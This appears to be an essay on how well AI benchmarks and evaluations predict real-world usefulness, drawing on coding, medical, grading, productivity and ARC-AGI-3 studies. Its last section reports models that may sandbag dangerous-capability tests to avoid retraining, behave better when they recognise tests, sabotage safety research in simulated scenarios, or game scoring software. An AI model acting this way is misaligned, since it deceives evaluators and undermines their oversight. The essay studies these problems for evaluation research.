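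These objections rule out applying the human validity figures to AI, but they are weaker against tests that make no claim about human traits. If scores on a set of coding tasks predict how useful a model will be to programmers, a company can use them without deciding whether the model is intelligent. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* makes the same point about hiring systems, where validation means justifying a particular use of a score.

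The evidence needed to interpret a score therefore depends on the claim being made. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, since reasoning also includes common sense and adapting to new situations.

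Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can rank models well, at least models trained on the same data, even when the scores change from one version of a test to another. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but not for one deciding whether a model can replace an employee, which requires comparing the model with a person.

### What evaluators of AI can and cannot learn

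The argument assumes that evaluators of AI have less outcome data than employers. This is true of many companies, but they could often collect more than any employer can. In Einhorn and Hogarth's account of hiring, the main obstacle to learning is that employers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. A company can remove this obstacle by giving a rejected model the same tasks as the chosen one and comparing the results. Graders can also mark the work without knowing who or what produced it, as they did in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Researchers can also change one detail, such as the order of the answer options, and test the same model again, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

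However, repeating the same tasks reduces the margin of error only up to a point. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of attempts across 100 tasks, and its chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one attempt per task, the margin of error for its success rate on similar work is about eight percentage points. With 100 attempts per task, the margin is still about six, because the extra attempts give no information about other tasks. Adding new tasks would reduce it much further.

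An evaluator who wants to know whether a test predicts usefulness needs many different models, just as a validation study needs many employees. If a test correlated at 0.42 with usefulness across ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.8. The uncertainty is greater if the models are related. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals.

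The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Stancil cites a count of 62 new models in 126 days. Even a product that keeps its name may change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. The firm's records imply that Zara conducted at least 32,000 interviews a week, which would take a manager who interviews 25 people a year more than 1,200 years. But the firm updated Zara three times during an evaluation from late March to the end of August 2026, in ways that could affect its behaviour. Results from April might not describe the agent that interviewed applicants in August.

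Another problem is that a model's training data may include the test questions. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, published by Transformer, points out that training data is so vast that developers are unlikely to remove every trace of a test from it. Employers want a work sample to resemble the job, but the more ordinary a task is, the more likely the training data is to contain something similar. Hume replaced the realistic test with puzzles in an unusual programming language, and he regretted the loss of realism. Carlini, by contrast, doesn't care whether a model has memorised an answer, as long as it is right. That makes sense for someone whose future questions will resemble those in the test, but memorised answers are misleading for a company with unfamiliar problems.

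A model's strengths also don't go together as a person's do. A model that beats most people at a difficult exam won't necessarily beat them at a simple task. Mollick observes that benchmarks, taken together, seem to measure some underlying ability, but that pattern comes from comparing models with one another rather than with people. A model that beats its rivals in mathematics will probably beat them in law too. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common factor may largely reflect the amount of computation used in training.

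An average score can hide these differences. MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, an improvement of 10 percentage points in law raises the total as much as one of 58 points in chemistry, a weighting that would suit very few employers.

### Ten ratings of one business idea

Mollick also asked several AI models to judge a proposal for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone. Each model rated the idea's viability ten times on a scale of 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another. Grok was enthusiastic and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical, while Mollick would have given the idea 2 at most.

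Consistency did not show which model was right. If two models' average ratings are four points apart, at least one must be wrong by two points or more. Asking each model another thousand times would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which model is closer to the correct rating. A supervisor's ratings also agree with each other much better than with another supervisor's. Averaging the models' ratings would not remove any upward bias they share.

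Ratings of a single idea also can't show what kind of disagreement this is. One model may be more generous and add three points to every proposal. It would then rank 100 proposals in the same order as a stricter model, and an investor who wanted the best ten could use either. But if the models disagree about which ideas are good, the choice of model matters a great deal. An evaluator would need ratings of many proposals to distinguish these cases, and would also need to know how the businesses fared to find out which model judges better. Nobody has tried this business, so Mollick's own rating of 2 is one more opinion.

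### Overconfidence in both directions

Weak methods alone don't show that verdicts on AI need wider margins, because evaluators may already allow for the weakness. Some evidence suggests that many don't. Transformer reports that surprisingly few benchmarks use statistics to compare models. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI help, but the tasks took 86. Their estimates for working without AI were close to the actual times.

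Overconfidence can also lead people to underrate AI. A manager who sees a model fail at one easy task and is certain that it can't do anything harder makes the same kind of mistake as one who trusts it with everything after an impressive demonstration. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace both mistakes to judging AI as one would judge a person. It is reasonable to doubt that a person who fails an easy problem can solve a hard one.

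The economists used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT solved 82% and people 67%. ChatGPT was as likely to solve the problems that people found hard as the ones they found easy. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of a person's results. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

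In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should handle ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, with 14.4 expected successes. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. In this case, rejecting the AI would lose more than three times as many expected successes as overusing it. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants chose it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

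The same habit can turn people against a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that was usually helpful. A parent who asked which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are equally useless, but a person might make the first mistake. Among parents who saw errors like the second, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw errors like the first.

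A later experiment found less evidence of this habit. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers suggest that both patterns of error were equally easy to notice, which may matter more to users than whether the errors resemble human ones.

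The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. If the tool had succeeded as often on the new diagrams, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, but average bids fell only from $0.27 to $0.21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected results different from the ones they had seen. But the pattern fits Moore and Healy's theory that people with imperfect information stay close to their earlier expectations, which would make them underrate a good tool and overrate a bad one.

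Experience with AI may not correct these beliefs. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that repeated use does not fully remove either overestimates or underestimates. People can also underrate AI because new models replace old ones quickly. A manager who tested a model carefully in spring and correctly rejected it may still be certain in autumn that AI can't do the job, although a newer model has since replaced the one she tested.

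## Studies of how well AI tests predict performance in use

Researchers can validate an AI test by comparing systems' scores with the results people get when using those systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles for such evidence, all of which introduced benchmarks at leading computer science conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Sixteen percent of the articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models' scores.

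The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still fail when the numbers are larger.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even without an argument for its validity, just as an interview can predict performance at a firm that has never checked whether it does.

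Benchmark scores can provide some evidence of what the benchmarks measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the standard idea from psychology that tests of the same ability should correlate, and that the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others. In the simplest model, each score combines the ability with an error specific to that test. If two mathematics benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with mathematical reasoning and have nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.81 with each other (0.90 × 0.90). But they would also correlate if developers had trained some models on questions from both. Even excellent tests of mathematical reasoning might not predict how useful a model is to an accountant.

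### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming allows a more direct check of whether test scores predict performance in use. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether the patch solves it. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch.

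METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, to see how consistent such decisions are. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

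Based on METR's counts, the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of problems, but the maintainers would have accepted their patches on only about 21%. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68, to adjust for the maintainers' strictness with human patches, raises it to a little over 30%. METR puts the remaining gap at 24 percentage points.

The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% comes from a sample of 47 and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The gap would be about 18 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

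The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore presents the gap as a reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% can solve 60% of real problems, and doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable work.

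The benchmark may still rank models well, since scores and acceptance rates both rose with newer models. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at release. That estimate is too uncertain to show that the gap between scores and acceptance rates is widening.

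Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding evaluations that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests can reject other solutions that work. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good patch. But these problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for tests that reject valid solutions, so other benchmarks may understate ability by more.

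### When a user comes between the model and the result

A medical experiment found a much larger gap. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and different colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

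The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the people who had used other sources.

A model tested alone is given the whole scenario, but a model helping a user gets only what the user types, and the user then has to pick out the right suggestion. The success rates at each step multiply. For example, if users described enough of the symptoms in 60% of cases and took up the right suggestion in 60% of those, a model that is right 95% of the time would lead them to the correct condition in only 34% of cases.

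All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms users haven't mentioned. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't answer questions about symptoms the scenario left out. So the exact figures are weak evidence of how current chatbots would perform. But the experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a medical test without benefiting the people who use it.

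Tests can predict a model's behaviour in use much better when they closely resemble that use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, reported in June 2026, drew on about 1.3 million conversations. Its predictions of how often a model would behave in particular ways were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour predicted once in 10,000 messages, an error of that size would mean a true rate of once in 15,000 or about once in 6,700. The method could not predict behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, which matters if a rare failure would do great harm. It also predicts how a model behaves, not how much it helps users. Few outside evaluators have as many conversations to work with as OpenAI did.

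### How often graders agree

Many professional tasks have no automated test, so evaluators need judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) drew tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, basing them on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

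Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. Two supervisors ranking a random pair of employees would be expected to agree 73% of the time at the reliability found in research, and 65% of the time in ordinary annual reviews.

The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how often a single expert is right. Suppose that one piece of work is always really better, that each expert recognises it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

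agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If graders make mistakes independently, agreement of 71% implies that each picks the better piece of work about 82% of the time. Random mistakes pull results towards 50%. If a model's work were better in 80% of comparisons, the experts would prefer it in only about 69%. Grader error therefore hardly affects a result near 50%, such as the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, but it can make a stronger model's lead look much smaller. This calculation is simplified, because graders could also call a tie and probably agree more often when one piece of work is much better.

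As with supervisors' ratings, a preference that the graders share would make them look more accurate than they are. If they all like polished formatting, they might overrate a model that produces elegant documents with wrong figures.

Scores on GDPval rose quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. However, EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

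Because expert grading is slow and expensive, developers increasingly use AI models as graders. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model as a judge at least some of the time, and 13.0% used human ratings. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time.

The automated grader's 66% agreement with experts is only five points below the experts' agreement with one another, but the difference in accuracy is probably larger. Under the same assumptions, the grader recognises the better work about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for one expert. An evaluator can cheaply offset random errors by adding more tasks, but this does not correct a consistent preference for a certain style.

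METR's study of patches shows why an evaluator needs to know the direction of a grader's errors as well as their number. The maintainers were inconsistent, but METR could measure the inconsistency and adjust for it using human-written patches. The automated tests applied fixed rules consistently from one run to the next, yet they passed many patches that the maintainers would have rejected.

### What developers believed about their own speed

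METR also tested whether developers know how much AI helps them. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

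The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and using the tools hardly reduced the error. A developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, just as an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. METR could measure the difference only because it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI.

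The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do any work without AI. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that this made it hard to form a control group, and criticises social media posts that presented the incomplete results as proof of an 18% gain.

METR (2026) reported that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI in the later trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. But developers who expect AI to save them the most time have the most reason to avoid working without it and to leave tasks they would want it for out of the trial. METR therefore thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain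 could be much larger than these estimates.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made the developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial saving. People can be wrong about the size of a benefit and still have some idea of where it is largest. A manager could reasonably ask staff which tasks to give to AI, but should not base a budget on the savings they report.

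Self-reported gains are now far larger than any the experiments measured. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The returning developers' 18% reduction in time taken corresponds to working only 1.2 times as fast.

The respondents used newer tools than the developers in the trial and did different work, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But two of the survey's results are reasons for caution. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the experienced developers in METR's trial.

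Other evidence suggests that at least some of the recent gains are large. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, used economic models to estimate the effect on researchers' total output, and every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled it.

Output increases less than the amount of code does because coding is only part of the job. If coding once took 60% of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.40 + 0.60/8, or 47.5%, of the time it used to, so the researcher is about 2.1 times as fast. Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI models write longer programs to do the same thing, the gain is smaller. He presents the estimate as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

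Someone who still cites the 2025 trial to show that AI slows programmers down is therefore also overconfident. The trial carefully measured 16 people using the tools available that spring, so it can't establish whether current tools slow programmers down.

### The same model under two setups

A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The leading models scored under 1% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

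In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the two models' failures mainly to faulty reasoning. A model would notice that pressing a button rotated an object, for example, but misunderstand how the game worked.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes another cause in a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of past moves with brief notes, but dropped the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh each time it acted. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much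 output.

This resembles the mistake of the admissions staff who gave applicants credit for lenient grading, except that here difficult conditions made the model look worse than it was. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted the point. The Decoder reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them. He added that comparisons between companies may become less equal when each uses its own settings, but he finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

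ARC Prize now publishes results for both standard and adapted setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses features that the developer designed for its own model. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

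| Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, leads on the adapted setup, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one, so the choice of setup affects the ranking as well as the scores. It also affects how much scores depend on the amount of reasoning allowed. When ARC Prize varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra could do, the model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

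The standard and adapted setups measure different things, so neither gives the true score. The standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, much as a structured interview does with candidates. A company that will use a model through its developer's own software learns more from the adapted setup. If it plans to connect the model to simple software of its own, the standard result may be a better guide, though the best test would use that software.

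Scores on ARC Prize's games are also easy to misread. A score reflects how many moves a model needs relative to a human baseline, which ARC Prize sets at the median for people who completed the level. People can solve all of the games, yet OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48%. A reader who assumed that people score 100% would therefore greatly underrate a model that scored 50%.

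The results also went out of date within months, whichever setup ARC Prize used. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and then 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In ARC Prize's competition on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal.

ARC Prize calls the perfect score on its games a major advance but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. It doesn't claim that a model that solves them can learn anything a person can.

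### Models that recognise tests

Job candidates know they are in an interview and behave accordingly. A language model may also recognise a test from its contents, such as an unusually neat scenario. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two ways this could mislead evaluators. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high score could lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it. Or it might behave more honestly and cooperatively in a safety test than it would in use.

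Suppose that 10% of models would behave dangerously in use, and that 95% of safe models pass a safety test. If only 10% of dangerous models pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. But if 80% of dangerous models pass because they detect the test, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the models detect it every time.

Evaluators have started to measure directly whether models recognize tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe methods that the UK's AI Security Institute applied to four models. In simulated scenarios, each model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The institute also examined whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use, and whether they tended to do so.

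A good test result can be weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Ivanov quotes an example from Anthropic's documentation for one of its models. In preliminary tests, the outside evaluator Apollo found no severe misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the results were not much evidence about the model's behaviour either way. Anthropic then suppressed an internal signal that helps the model distinguish tests from ordinary conversations, and misbehaviour increased moderately. This suggests that the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. But suppressing the signal may have had side effects, so the size of the increase is an uncertain guide to how the model would behave in use.

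The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they had tested, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test more often. Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce good behaviour in tests.

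A model can also raise its score without doing the task. In 2025, METR reported that some leading models had done this by exploiting flaws in the scoring software. An evaluator can catch this by reading the record of what a model did, but the record of a long task may be too long for anyone to read in full, and a second model used to check it can make mistakes.

These problems matter most when a developer uses tests to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults in their goals that nobody has noticed. The argument rests on several weaker claims, including one from experience with earlier models and one from Anthropic's assessment of the current ones. Two independent findings that each cut the odds of a hidden fault to a fifth would together cut them to a twenty-fifth, but the second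 adds little if both rely on tests that a faulty model would recognise. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review, though it removed nothing.

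METR had extensive access to other unpublished data for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
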